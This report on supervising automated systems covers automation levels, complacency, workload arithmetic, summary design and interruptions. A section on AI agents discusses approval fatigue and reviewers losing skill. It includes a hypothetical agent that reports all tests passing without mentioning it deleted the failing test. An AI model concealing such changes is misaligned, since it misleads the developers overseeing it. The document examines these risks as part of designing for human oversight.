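| Perceived workload | −0.24 | Narrowly not |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | Narrowly |

More automation tended to improve results while it worked and worsen them when it failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The damage seemed most likely when automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. If that boundary is real, designers could automate the analysis, which took half the operator's time in the earlier breakdown of a 2-minute event, and still leave the choice of action to the operator.

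Tau measures how consistent a trend is, so an average of +0.51 does not mean that performance improved by half. The result for performance after a failure comes from only nine of the experiments. Five had the expected negative relationship, two had none, and two had a positive one, though one of those was close to zero. The study by Endsley and Kiris was among the clearest, with a tau of −0.84 for both performance after the failure and situation awareness. Perceived workload in that study had no consistent relationship with automation, so participants had the drawbacks of automation without feeling much relief.

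### The objection from realistic control rooms

Jamieson and Skraaning object in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that most of this evidence comes from students doing laboratory tasks after at most a few hours of training. Only four of the 18 experiments had participants who were not students, and in one of those, military personnel did tasks outside their expertise.

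The results of those four experiments varied. Military personnel planning routes for unmanned aircraft performed worse in normal operation as automation increased. A study of other military personnel, using futuristic scenarios, found no consistent relationship. Airline pilots in a full-scale simulator performed better with more automation, but the meta-analysis gives no figure for their performance after a failure. For air traffic controllers, there was no consistent relationship on any of the measures, including performance after a failure.

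Jamieson and Skraaning also compared four levels of automation for operating procedures in an experiment where licensed nuclear operators worked through complex scenarios in a full-scale control room simulator. Normal performance and perceived workload had no consistent relationship with automation. Situation awareness rose with automation, contrary to what the trade-off predicts, and the effect was large.

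They accept that the trade-off may hold for simple work, but argue that designers of complex plants have no good reason to rely on it. They also doubt that complex systems fit on a single scale of automation, and cite several airlines that started with fixed levels in their cockpit policies and then dropped them. Pilots switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions separately, in combinations that have no natural order.

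Their paper was a reply to David Kaber, who had acknowledged that the experiments were inconsistent but defended level-based models as handy and the best guidance available. In the same debate, Wickens, a co-author of the meta-analysis, defended the trade-off model in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017). He argued that simpler and more elaborate versions of the model could answer some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design. Endsley also contributed an article in 2018, which her company, SA Technologies, lists as *Level of automation forms a key aspect of autonomy design*.

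The objection is a good reason not to apply the averages directly to a power station, but it is weaker evidence that experienced operators escape the trade-off. Jamieson and Skraaning's comparison gives no figure for how their nuclear operators performed after returning to manual control, which is when the trade-off would be expected to cause harm. Among the five studies of non-students, only the one with air traffic controllers has such a figure. A single null result could mean that expertise protects people or that the study was too small to detect the harm.

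The meta-analysis shows that the trade-off occurs in short tasks with newly trained people, but the control room evidence shows that it is not universal, at least for situation awareness. A study that could settle the question for experts would need licensed operators, several degrees of automation, a failure that forces a takeover, and enough crews to detect a moderate effect. Studies of partly automated cars are also inconclusive. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe earlier findings as mixed, with some studies reporting unsuitable levels of workload and others reporting about the same workload as in manual driving.

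### A shift with 4.8 errors

The running example gives an idea of what weak supervision costs. The system takes 30 events an hour, or 240 tasks in an 8-hour shift. Suppose it gets 2% of them wrong and the supervisor catches 30% of the errors (both rates are invented):

240 tasks × 2% = 4.8 errors

4.8 errors × 70% missed = about 3.4 errors that get through

A catch rate of 30% is plausible. In another experiment in the 1992 report by Parasuraman and colleagues, the software occasionally performed an automated task slightly wrong, and participants had to report these deviations after finishing a block. They reported 50% of the deviations in steering, 40% in monitoring the gauges and 25% in managing fuel. These figures are only a rough guide, because participants may have noticed other deviations and forgotten them.

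At 20 seconds a check, the supervisor in the example spends 80 minutes of the shift checking and finds one or two errors. An error occurs about every 100 minutes. Everything is fine in 49 checks out of 50, so someone might understandably start to skim.

Even so, the automation may be worth having. Without it, this operator would end the shift with 80 unhandled events, compared with 3.4 uncaught errors when using it. The two are hard to compare, though, because an uncaught error looks like finished work, while an unhandled event stays visible in the queue.

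A more reliable system can also make up for a less attentive supervisor. If the error rate fell to 0.5%, there would be 1.2 errors a shift, and a supervisor who caught only 10% would miss about 1.1, less than a third as many as before. This assumes all errors do equal harm. If better engineering removes the minor errors and leaves the strange, serious ones, the number of errors will fall much more than the harm they cause.

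### Overseeing AI agents

AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks, such as changing code or sending messages, with little human direction. Many ask the user for permission before certain actions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that in this arrangement "oversight degrades the overseer" by wearing down the abilities that oversight depends on.

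Agents can take costly or irreversible actions, such as deleting files or making payments. Testing beforehand cannot cover every sequence of steps an agent might choose, so someone has to supervise it while it runs. That person is usually also the user, who wants the task finished. The agent produces plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than anyone can read them, and keeps asking for approval. Users then develop approval fatigue and stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

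The argument about long-term effects closely follows Bainbridge. People who hand over demanding work get less practice at finding evidence, questioning claims and understanding the task in depth, which are the abilities they need to judge an agent's work. Beginners may never develop these abilities. Experienced programmers who use an agent to write in an unfamiliar language are also at risk, because their general confidence may exceed their knowledge of that language.

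Mitchell and colleagues add a danger that Bainbridge's control systems did not have. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback. If they treat approvals as a sign of success, and tired users approve whatever sounds fluent, training could reward confident, easily skimmed explanations, which would make careful review less likely. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and do not claim to have observed it.

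#### What researchers have measured

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper and contains no experiment. Some of the evidence it cites relates more directly to supervision than the rest.

The closest evidence concerns review quality. Mitchell and colleagues cite research by Dhanorkar and colleagues on experienced developers who oversee coding agents. The developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both shortcuts could let errors through, but we can't tell from their use how many errors people miss. A shortcut that works 99% of the time may be reasonable for a minor change.

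The paper's evidence for approval fatigue comes partly from users, one of whom called the work "stultifying". Their accounts are good evidence that the work is tedious, but much weaker evidence that accuracy falls, since people can be bored and still careful.

On deskilling, Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of sustained AI use that report skill loss and weaker critical thinking, and initial EEG evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But writing an essay is a different task from supervising an agent, and a change in brain connectivity during a task does not establish a lasting loss of ability. To measure deskilling directly, researchers would have to test people on the same work without AI, before and after months of using it, and compare them with similar people who had not used it. The laboratory experiments on complacency lasted only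 about two hours, which is too short to measure deskilling.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show whether a supervisor is checking the work carefully. In the running example, a perfect supervisor would approve 98% of the system's work, only two percentage points less than one who approved everything without looking. If the rate rises over several months, either the supervisor has become careless or the system has improved. Falling review times are just as ambiguous, because people get faster with practice.

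Planting known errors, which Mitchell and colleagues suggest as one way to monitor supervisors, would separate these explanations. If a supervisor catches 12 of 20 planted errors in January and 6 of 20 comparable ones in June, the supervision has probably got worse, whether or not the system has changed. They warn that this monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that employers might use the results for performance reviews. Supervisors might then learn to spot the planted errors and neglect everything else.

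#### Objections

Some object that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it does not show that people will fail to adapt. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that agents are changing faster than people can learn their weaknesses, which would make experience with last year's agent a poor guide to this year's.

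Mitchell and colleagues partly accept the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but they point out that users rarely study explanations in detail and that explanations can be wrong. A better interface is also unlikely to help a supervisor who has been approving requests for six hours.

A third objection is that agents will become reliable enough to need little supervision. Mitchell and colleagues answer that current evidence doesn't support this and that some failures are unavoidable in systems meant to serve people with conflicting needs. The running example gives the objection more support, since a fourfold cut in the error rate outweighed a large drop in vigilance. But for agents that can delete a database, the severity of the worst error matters more than the average number of errors.

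### Returning tasks, practising and making the system visible

The most direct way to keep operators involved is to give them back some of the work. Bainbridge suggests a short period of hands-on control in each shift. In a 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues tested rapid switching between manual and automated control with 24 people doing three flight tasks. Three groups of six each had one task automated for ten minutes between two ten-minute periods of manual control, and repeated this cycle four times. A fourth group had no automation. Returning to manual control caused no significant lasting drop in performance. People did better on some of the other tasks while the automation was on, but this benefit shrank with practice.

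This is mildly encouraging. The experiment shows that handing tasks back and forth need not be disruptive, although groups of six could easily be too small to reveal a real disadvantage. Ten minutes is also too short for anyone to lose a skill, so the experiment cannot show that handing tasks back and forth preserves skill over years.

Returning work also uses up some of the time that automation saved. If the system in the running example hands back 6 of its 30 events each hour, the sum becomes:

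16 events × 2 minutes + 24 checks × 20 seconds = 32 + 8 = 40 minutes, a load of 67%

This is just within the 70% rule of thumb, so the operator can handle it in a normal hour. In a busy hour they probably can't, and the system should keep the work. The operator then practises mostly on calm days and easy cases. This maintains basic skills and familiarity with the plant, but operators need other preparation for rare emergencies.

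Simulators can give operators some of the practice they lose when a system runs automatically. According to Bainbridge, a very simple simulator is enough to teach the basic behaviour of a process, but fast and accurate reactions require a realistic one. Training for faults that develop over time also requires a simulator that changes over time, since a picture of the control panel shows only the end state. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training should teach general strategies for diagnosis as well as set responses. Bainbridge finds it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to use their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation. Simulator practice addresses the loss of skill, but operators still need to find out what the real plant is doing when they take over.

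The operator needs to see the state of the system and what the automation is doing to it. Automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it. If a pipe leaks slowly, the controller may keep opening a valve to hold the pressure steady, and the operator sees normal pressure until the valve can open no further. Displaying the valve's unusual movement would warn the operator earlier than displaying the pressure. Bainbridge's rule is that automatic systems should fail obviously, but the "OK" light in the complacency experiments stayed green whenever the automation missed a malfunction.

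Bainbridge also recognised that operators will not keep watching a display if the system almost never fails, so important changes need an alarm as well. If the operator has to follow the computer's decisions in detail, the computer must make them by methods and at a speed that a person can follow, even where this is technically less efficient. An AI agent that completes fifty steps in a minute is too fast to follow, however complete its log is. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent should finish a logical unit of work and then present all its changes together. This makes related actions easier to judge, but an irreversible action within the unit would still need approval first.

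Complacency is harder to treat. People stayed alert in the laboratory when the automation's reliability varied, but deliberately making a real system fail more often would be perverse, and Bainbridge warns that operators would stop trusting it. Planting errors is safer if the system removes them before they can do harm. Scheduled breaks and rotation may also help, since they don't depend on supervisors noticing their own lapses. Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several such measures but have not tested the combination.

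Some failures happen too quickly for any of these remedies to work. Bainbridge advises shutting the process down automatically where this is simple and cheap, and relying on automatic protection where a failure develops within seconds. She concludes that nobody should build a process if reliable protection is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

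## On-demand detail: what a summary saves and what it can hide

Automation relieves operators by taking tasks away from them. On-demand detail is a less drastic approach that leaves decisions with operators and reduces their reading by showing summaries they can open for more detail. Operators still practise the work, but with less information in view.

Filtering, by contrast, removes information that the operator cannot get back. Suppose a power line trips and the equipment around it sends forty messages. If the dispatcher's screen shows "Line 4 tripped" and a click opens the forty messages, the detail is available on demand. If the software has discarded the messages, it has filtered them. The two screens look the same until the dispatcher needs a message. Moving whole messages to another device for later reading is a form of delay, because the operator doesn't get even a summary at the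 time.

### Overview first

Shneiderman's *The Eyes Have It* (1996) gave designers of information displays a well-known rule: "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand." The user starts with a view of the whole collection, zooms in on the interesting part and filters out items that don't matter. Once a few dozen items remain, the user clicks on one to see its details. One of Shneiderman's examples is the program LifeLines, which can show a patient's medical history as a compact timeline. Clicking on a medication brings up the related visit report, prescription and lab test.

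Shneiderman had in mind people exploring collections of films, documents or records, which he thought should be "a joyous experience". These users control the filter and can widen it again. A dispatcher in a storm has no time to explore. The software has usually done the zooming and filtering in advance, and the operator only chooses which items to open. In a control room, the overview therefore has to show where it is worth looking deeper.

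An emergency on an Airbus A380 shows what can happen when a crew gets the details without an overview. Mosier, Fischer and colleagues (2017), in *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I*, describe Qantas Flight 32, which had an engine failure after taking off from Singapore in November 2010. Debris from the engine damaged many other systems. For more than 90 minutes, the crew responded to a stream of alerts, which often prompted actions they had already completed, while a fuel leak made the aircraft increasingly unbalanced. They could plan the landing only after they set the alerts aside and worked out which systems they could still use. They landed safely. A short list of working systems would probably have helped them more than another page about each failure.

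### Four ways to condense a record

Software can shorten a record by selecting, grouping, abstracting or rewriting. Here is what each method might do with the forty messages about Line 4.

| Method | What the dispatcher might see | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting | The three messages with the highest priority | The decisive message has a low priority |
| Grouping | "40 messages: Line 4" | One unrelated fault disappears into the group |
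| Abstracting | "Spare capacity in this area: 8%" | The figure hides which line is close to its limit |
| Rewriting by a language model | "Line 4 tripped after a lightning strike. Neighbouring lines can carry the load." | The record contains no lightning strike |

All four methods can omit something important or pass on false information from a faulty sensor, like the valve reading at Milford Haven. Selecting and grouping copy entries from the record, and abstracting calculates a figure by a fixed rule, so an engineer can trace a false result to an input or to the rule. Rewriting adds another risk because a language model composes new text. It produces a likely sequence of words given the record and its training, and nothing in that process guarantees that the record supports every statement. For example, "after a lightning strike" is a likely phrase in a report of a line tripping during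 a storm, whether or not lightning struck.

Abstracting can save the most thought, since the operator may have less to analyze as well as less to read. A display of the flow into and out of a vessel saves the operator from comparing several gauges. But the designer has to choose in advance the right relationship to show. Feigh and colleagues note that a system can also lower the quality of information if the full version would arrive too late, for example by replacing video with a series of still images. They consider it imperative that users still get the information they need for their work, whichever method the designer uses.

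In *Towards an AI assistant for human grid operators* (2021), Marot, Rozier and colleagues propose combining several of these methods for dispatchers at RTE, the French electricity transmission company. Dispatchers there use separate applications on many screens and have to connect the alarms themselves, which Marot and colleagues think is manageable with up to about ten applications. Their proposed interface, called hypervision, would combine information into tasks and show only what is relevant to the most urgent one. A dispatcher might see "relieve Line 7 before 18:00" instead of a page of alarms.

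They hope this design will use anchoring bias, people's tendency to rely too heavily on the first information they see. This tendency helps dispatchers if the first thing they see is a well-chosen task, but it makes the software's mistake harder to correct if the software has misunderstood the situation.

### What a summary saves

Suppose the operator in the running example spends 30 seconds reading each event's summary, then opens 10 of the hour's 40 records and spends the usual 2 minutes on each. As before, the figures are illustrative.

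40 summaries × 30 seconds + 10 records × 2 minutes = 20 + 20 = 40 minutes, a load of 67%

This halves the original 80 minutes without automating any decision. But if the operator opens every record, the summaries only add reading, and the total is 20 + 80 = 100 minutes, a load of 167%. In this example, the summaries save time only if the operator opens fewer than 30 of the 40 records. To stay within the 70% rule of thumb, the operator can open at most 11.

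Summaries therefore work best when most events are routine and the operator can recognise them as routine from the summary. During a major disturbance, many events may need a closer look at once, so the saving shrinks when the operator needs it most. A designer who measures the saving only during normal operation will overestimate it for a major disturbance.

The calculation also assumes that 30 seconds is enough for an event when the operator doesn't open its record. Phoning someone or adjusting a setting would add to that time.

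### The price of a click

People look up information less often when doing so takes even slightly longer. *The Soft Constraints Hypothesis* (Gray, Sims and colleagues, 2006) describes a 2004 experiment by Gray and Fu in which participants programmed a simulated video recorder. One group could always see the show's channel, day and times in a window just below the recorder. A second group had to click on a grey box to uncover each value. A third group had the same boxes but had to memorise the values before starting.

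Gray and Fu estimated that a look took about half a second for the first group and 1 to 1.5 seconds for the second. The group that had memorised the values made the fewest errors and needed the fewest attempts, while the group with the grey boxes did worst. The first two groups could check the correct values at any time, but they often relied on imperfect memory instead.

*The Influence of Source and Cost of Information Access* (Gray and Fu, 2000), an earlier report on this task, found that people who had to click grey boxes to see the values uncovered an average of only 1.31 values per show in successful attempts, although each show had a start time, an end time, a day and a channel. They made 149 of these checks just before entering a value and only 33 just after, when the purpose would have been to verify it. In this report, they did not need significantly more attempts than the group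 that could always see the values, so the evidence that people skip checks is stronger than the evidence that one extra click makes their work worse.

Three later experiments by Gray and colleagues isolated the effect of delay more clearly. Students copied a pattern of eight coloured blocks and had to uncover the original to see it each time. They looked an average of 6.4 times per pattern when it appeared as soon as they moved the mouse over it, and 4.1 times when it appeared after one second. With the delay, their first look also grew longer, from 1.2 to 2.3 seconds, because they were memorising more blocks at once. In another experiment, the delay ranged from zero to 3.2 seconds, and the number of looks fell as the delay grew.

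Gray and colleagues' explanation is that people choose whichever mixture of looking and remembering seems fastest over the next few seconds, even if it leads to more errors and takes longer overall.

A dispatcher has more reason to be careful than a student copying coloured blocks, and one who suspects a fire will surely wait three seconds for a page to open. But most events don't raise such a suspicion, and an operator who handles 40 an hour can save a little time on each by not opening the record. Records should therefore open as quickly as possible, and the most useful details should ideally appear beside the summary so that a glance is enough.

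### Looking at a plant through a keyhole

In older nuclear control rooms, every dial, alarm and switch had a fixed place on a wall or desk, and operators walked along the panels to read them. Modern control rooms put the same information on a few screens. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Effects of Interface Management Tasks On Crew Performance and Safety* (2002) notes that such a system may have thousands of pages, most out of sight at any moment. Researchers call this limited view the keyhole effect. An interviewer for the Commission asked how operators find their way around a system with more than 1,100 displays.

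Finding and arranging pages takes work. The 2002 study examined this work through published research, interviews with experts from several industries, walk-throughs at seven process plants and two simulator studies. It found that the work can harm performance in two ways. Operators may give so much attention to the screens that they neglect the plant, or they may stop retrieving pages when they are busy and make decisions without information they need.

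Operators often used whatever display was already in front of them, even if another would have suited the task better. Some were reluctant to search for pages even when they weren't busy, possibly because they didn't know where to look or had never learned to set up a display. In some cases they didn't know the information existed, a problem that a faster computer would not fix. The investigators found very few studies that directly examined the problem in complex work, so these findings rest on varied observations but few controlled comparisons.

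People can miss details that are within reach. Mosier and colleagues describe a 2007 incident on American Airlines Flight 1400, whose pilots saw a warning light soon after taking off from St. Louis. The light meant that a valve used to start one of the engines had stuck open. The pilots weren't sure how to interpret it and did not open the relevant checklist in their handbook. Moments later, the engine fire alarm sounded, which appeared to surprise the first officer, who had not expected a stuck valve to cause a fire. The light was a very short summary of a problem that the handbook covered in detail, and it gave the pilots little idea of how much they needed that detail.

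A common answer to the keyhole effect is a large overview display that always shows the state of the whole plant. However, Fernandes, Braseth and McDonald write in *Measuring nuclear control room operators' performance in the context of overview displays* that little documentation exists of how such displays affect human performance. Designers have good reasons to use them, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

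### Hiding alarms from reactor crews

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (2000) tested on-demand detail more directly. Six crews, each with two professional nuclear operators, worked through 16 trials in a full-scale simulator at Halden, Norway. The trials covered eight alarm designs, each in one simple and one complex scenario.

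Software identified alarms that the operators were unlikely to need. In some trials it hid these alarms but let the operators call them up, and in others it moved them to a separate low-priority list that stayed visible. Both arrangements have drawbacks in theory. A hidden alarm may matter in a situation that the designers did not foresee, and calling it up takes work. A visible list avoids that work but can distract operators from more important alarms.

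Removing nuisance alarms cut the total by about 50%, and removing redundant ones as well cut it by about 75%. The operators preferred the largest reduction. They also preferred hiding the removed alarms to showing them in a separate list, which rarely contained anything useful and could be read by mistake. They did not want the system to delete the alarms, because they used them to confirm what had happened. Across the scenarios, they identified no important information that the software had removed.

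However, the crews' performance hardly changed. All of them detected the disturbances and handled them effectively under every design, and the choice of design had few significant effects on plant performance, situation awareness or workload. The investigators concluded that the designs were generally good and that operators adapted by getting information from other displays. The results are reassuring about safety, but cutting the alarms by three quarters did not produce a large, consistent fall in workload. Six crews are too few to rule out a modest one.

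The other displays also protected the crews against omissions. If the software hid an important alarm, an operator could still notice the temperature that triggered it on a process display. A security analyst or nurse who works mainly from written summaries may have no second view of events.

### When an omission removes the reason to look

The full record is a safeguard against a poor summary, but the operator decides whether to open it by reading that summary. If the summary omits the fact that makes an event serious, the operator has no reason to open the record. Suppose the record for Line 4 notes that a repair crew is working on the line, but the summary reads "Line 4 tripped, ready to restore". The event then looks routine to the operator.

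Over an 8-hour shift, the operator in the running example reads 320 summaries. Suppose 2% lack a decisive fact, and the operator opens 25% of records whether or not anything is missing (both rates are invented):

320 summaries × 2% = 6.4 with a decisive omission

6.4 omissions × 75% of records left closed = 4.8 that stay unseen

This assumes that the operator always finds the missing fact after opening a record, and is as likely to open the records of serious events with omissions as any others. In practice, the operator will mostly open records whose summaries look worrying, and the summaries of these serious events look harmless. If the operator opened only 10% of the records for these events, about 5.8 omissions would stay unseen.

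If the operator opened half of the records, unseen omissions would fall from 4.8 to 3.2, but the load would rise from 67% to 100%. Halving the omission rate to 1% would reduce unseen omissions to 2.4 without taking any of the operator's time. It is usually better to improve the summaries than to have the operator open more records.

#### Automation bias

Operators may also take a summary that shows no problems as evidence that nothing is wrong. This is a form of automation bias, in which people rely on an automated output, or the absence of one, instead of looking for evidence themselves. Automation bias differs from complacency, which concerns how much an operator checks the system, but the two often occur together.

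Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated both forms of the bias in a 1999 flight simulation experiment. Students monitored instruments with or without a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to announce. They also followed its wrong recommendations, even though fully reliable instruments available to them contradicted it. Students without the aid did better on the monitoring task.

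Professionals can make similar errors. In a 2004 study of mammography, Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues examined a program that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. When the program failed to mark a cancer, experienced film readers who used it were less likely to recognise the cancer than readers who worked without it. Readers using the program had the X-ray in front of them, whereas operators with on-demand detail have to request the evidence. The effect could plausibly be stronger for those operators, although neither experiment tested that.

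Despite these results, an aid that finds many problems people would have overlooked can still improve their work overall. The danger is greatest when operators decide that an event needs no further attention because the system did not flag it.

### Errors in language-model summaries

Medicine provides some of the clearest measurements of errors in summaries written by language models. Clinicians write long records, have little time to read them and can judge which omissions matter. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026), a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, cites a comparison by Van Veen and colleagues of summaries written by language models and medical experts. The models' summaries were comparable to the experts' in 45% of cases, better in 36% and worse in the rest, about a fifth.

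Even if summaries match experts' on average, any one of them can be incomplete or false. In the same checklist, reported rates of hallucination, meaning statements that the source does not support, range from 1.47% to 61.6%. This range is too wide for a typical rate to be useful. Studies can differ in the model, the kind of record and what they count as an error. A rate per summary is also not comparable to a rate per sentence, since a ten-sentence summary has ten chances to contain a false one.

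*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025) examined summaries that two older models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, wrote of 100 emergency visits. Reviewers compared the summaries with the doctors' original notes and recorded inaccuracies, hallucinations and omissions. The models could write accurate summaries but sometimes invented information or left out clinically relevant facts. Different kinds of error seemed to occur in different parts of the summary, which could help clinicians decide where to look. On average, an individual error had little potential for harm.

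That last result matters for the running example, because its 2% counts only omissions of decisive facts. A model could omit minor details far more often without misleading anyone about what to do. But a low average can still include a few dangerous errors that an operator has to worry about.

The errors were more troubling in *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* (2025). Developers had fine-tuned the models (trained them further) to summarise reports on mechanical thrombectomy, a procedure in which doctors remove a blood clot from an artery in the brain. Four of the seven had hallucination rates of 23% to 25%. About 45% of the hallucinations gave the wrong side for the vessel, and another 31% named the wrong vessel as the one the doctors had reopened. One summary described a successful procedure as unsuccessful.

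A sentence with "left" in place of "right" is just as fluent and specific as the correct one. According to the paper, these reports repeat the names of sides and vessels so often that a model can easily combine them incorrectly. Power grids and computer networks also have many components with similar names, so incident summaries there could contain the same kind of error.

The models in both studies are well behind current ones, so their error rates should not be applied to newer models. Safety in actual use is hard to judge from this research. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review by Bednarczyk and colleagues of 30 studies, only two of which tested a model on data from other institutions or populations, and only one of which analysed the risks to patient safety. Error rates from an evaluation also don't show how many errors a busy clinician would notice.

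Software work adds another complication, because an AI agent may summarise its own actions. An agent could report that all tests pass without mentioning that it deleted the one that failed. The developer would have to open the list of changed files to find the deletion, but would have little reason to do so because the summary and the tests would both look fine.

### How much reasoning to show

When a system recommends an action, the designer must also decide how much of its reasoning to show. Too little makes the recommendation hard to judge, but a long explanation makes operators do the reading that the summary was meant to save them.

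In a 2016 experiment by Joseph Mercado and colleagues, participants managed several unmanned vehicles with the help of a planning agent. The agent showed only its plan, the plan and its reasoning, or the plan, its reasoning, and its predictions with their uncertainty. Participants chose better between plans when they had more information, and their workload and response time did not measurably increase.

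Julia Wright and colleagues got a less straightforward result in the same year. Their participants guided a convoy while a route-planning aid suggested changes, about a third of which were wrong. People were better at rejecting bad suggestions when the aid displayed the reasons for them. When it displayed still more information, their performance got worse again and automation bias increased.

How much reasoning a system should show probably depends on whether it helps the operator tell a good recommendation from a bad one. An estimate of uncertainty can do that. More facts about a route may just take up attention, especially when the operator also has to watch for threats. Neither experiment supports a fixed rule such as "always show more", so a designer would need to test the explanation at operators' actual workload.

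Experienced operators tend to ask for brevity, as the air traffic controllers who helped design CODA did. Marot and colleagues likewise recommend that an assistant keep its messages shorter in tense situations. Short messages are sensible as long as they include whatever would change the decision. Leaving the last three words out of "Restore Line 4, crew location unconfirmed" could lead an operator to energize the line and kill someone working on it.

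### What the remedies cost

Designers can try to make summaries safer by listing omissions, showing uncertainty, linking claims to their sources or having operators judge some events before seeing the summary. Each of these measures takes operator time. The table uses invented times and starts from the 40 minutes of work an hour, a load of 67%.

| Remedy | Extra work in an hour | New load |
|---|---|---|
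| State what the summary left out | 5 seconds on each of 40 summaries | 43 minutes (72%) |
| Show uncertainty | 3 seconds on each summary, plus 3 more records opened | 48 minutes (80%) |
| Link claims to their sources | One 10-second check for each summary | 47 minutes (78%) |
| Judge before seeing the summary | 4 records read that would have stayed closed | 48 minutes (80%) |

Any one of these would put the operator slightly or moderately above the 70% rule of thumb. All four together would take 66 minutes an hour, a load of 110%, so the designer has to choose among them. The best choice depends on which errors are most likely.

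A statement of what a summary leaves out works well if it is specific. "37 messages hidden" doesn't help the operator decide whether to open them, and operators will soon stop reading it if it appears on every summary. "Hidden: 36 repeats, 1 maintenance note" might lead the dispatcher to the repair crew. Software that selects or groups messages can produce this list exactly because it tracks what it hid. A language model that rewrites a record has no such list, and a second model that writes one by comparing the summary with the record may also leave things out.

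Accurate uncertainty labels can direct attention to doubtful statements. The thrombectomy paper suggests giving each statement a confidence score and flagging or removing those below a threshold. Flagging is safer, because if a removed statement was true, the reader can't see that anything is missing. Confidence scores also apply only to what the summary contains, so a repair crew left out of the summary gets no score. The system can fill part of this gap by reporting on the data as well as the text. Marot and colleagues recommend telling operators when data are missing or of poor quality, and whether a result is certain or only probable.

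Links to sources are a good defence against false statements. With a link, an operator could check which side of the brain a summary refers to in perhaps 10 seconds, instead of reading the whole record for 2 minutes. But links help only if operators use them, and the grey-box experiment suggests that people seldom verify something they think they already know. Showing the source sentence beside the claim would remove the need to click. Even then, operators would see sources only for the facts the summary mentions, so a summary could link every claim to the right source and still omit the decisive fact.

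Having operators judge each event from the original record before they see the summary protects against both omissions and anchoring. It is also the slowest method. Doing it for every event would take 80 minutes to read the records and 20 minutes to read the summaries, the same 100 minutes as opening everything.

Checking a small sample of closed records takes little time but catches few omissions directly. In the running example, 240 records a shift stay closed, and 4.8 of them contain a decisive fact that the summary left out. An operator who reads 4 of these records an hour, or 32 a shift, will find about 0.6 of the 4.8. The sample is mainly useful for measuring how good the summaries are. A supervisor who collects the results over several weeks can tell whether the omission rate is nearer 2% or 0.2%, provided that the software or a random draw chooses the records. Operators would tend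 to pick records that already look suspicious.

Designers can also reserve a fixed place for facts they know will always matter. A dispatcher's summary could always have a field for people working on the line, filled directly from the maintenance system regardless of what a language model writes beside it. If the maintenance system doesn't respond, the field should read "unknown" rather than stay blank, because an operator could take a blank to mean that nobody is there. Operators can read such a field at a glance, but it cannot cover a decisive fact that nobody anticipated, so they still need access to the full record and some practice in reading it.

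## Deferred notification: which alerts can wait and what waiting costs

A summary makes an event quicker to read, but the operator still has to read it when it arrives. Deferred notification delays the alert, usually because the operator is busy.

Other arrangements also keep an alert off the screen, and people easily confuse them with deferral.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Does the operator hear of it later? | Example |
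|---|---|---|---|
| Deferral | The system | Yes | News of a weak battery in a substation waits until the dispatcher has finished a switching sequence |
| Suppression | The designer | No | A low-flow alarm stays silent while its pump is switched off on purpose |
| Shelving | The operator | Yes, if the problem is still there when the time limit runs out | A dispatcher silences a flickering sensor for an hour |
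| Removing a false alarm | An engineer | There is nothing to hear | A technician replaces the sensor |

Removing a false alarm loses nothing. Suppression also reduces the work permanently, provided the designer was right about when the alarm is irrelevant. An operator who shelves an alarm has at least seen it and may remember it. Deferral leaves work waiting that the operator may not know about.

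### What an interruption costs

Dealing with the weak battery takes 2 minutes at any time of day, so the main benefit of holding the alert is avoiding an interruption. Someone who breaks off a task has to find their place again afterwards, and sometimes they never go back to it.

McFarlane (2002), in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, describes a Northwest Airlines crew preparing to leave Detroit. An air traffic controller interrupted their checklist with new taxiing instructions and a warning about possible windshear, a sudden change in the wind. The crew didn't resume the checklist and took off without setting the flaps. When the aircraft got into trouble moments later, the crew blamed windshear, and the aircraft crashed. The interruption may have contributed both to the crew's failure to set the flaps and, because it included the windshear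 warning, to their misdiagnosis of the problem.

McFarlane reviews earlier experiments in which people worked more slowly just after an interruption and made more mistakes. They also remembered less about the interrupted task if the interruption resembled it. In one set of studies, interruptions improved performance on simple tasks but worsened it on complex ones. A dispatcher who has to read one alarm while tracing the cause of another is therefore likely to perform worse and remember less, because the work is complex and the two alarms contain many similar names and numbers.

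Suppose the operator in the running example stops a task for each of the 40 events and needs 20 seconds (an invented figure) to refocus on it afterward. Refocusing adds about 13 minutes an hour and raises the load from 133% to 156%.

### Four ways to time an interruption

McFarlane distinguishes four methods of interruption, using the example of an operator who steers a drone while eight software agents look for anything that could affect its mission. With immediate interruption, an agent that finds something makes the operator stop steering and deal with it at once. With negotiated interruption, the agent announces that it has found something, and the operator decides when, or whether, to look. With mediated interruption, the agents report to a go-between, such as a program on a handheld device, which controls when their reports reach the operator. With scheduled interruption, the agents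 report only at fixed times, such as every 15 minutes.

In the experiment, 36 people played a computer game while a matching task interrupted them. Negotiation was the best method overall, but immediate interruption was best when small differences in response time were critical.

Negotiation works less well for someone who is already overloaded, because the announcement may go unanswered, just as requests for permission from automation do.

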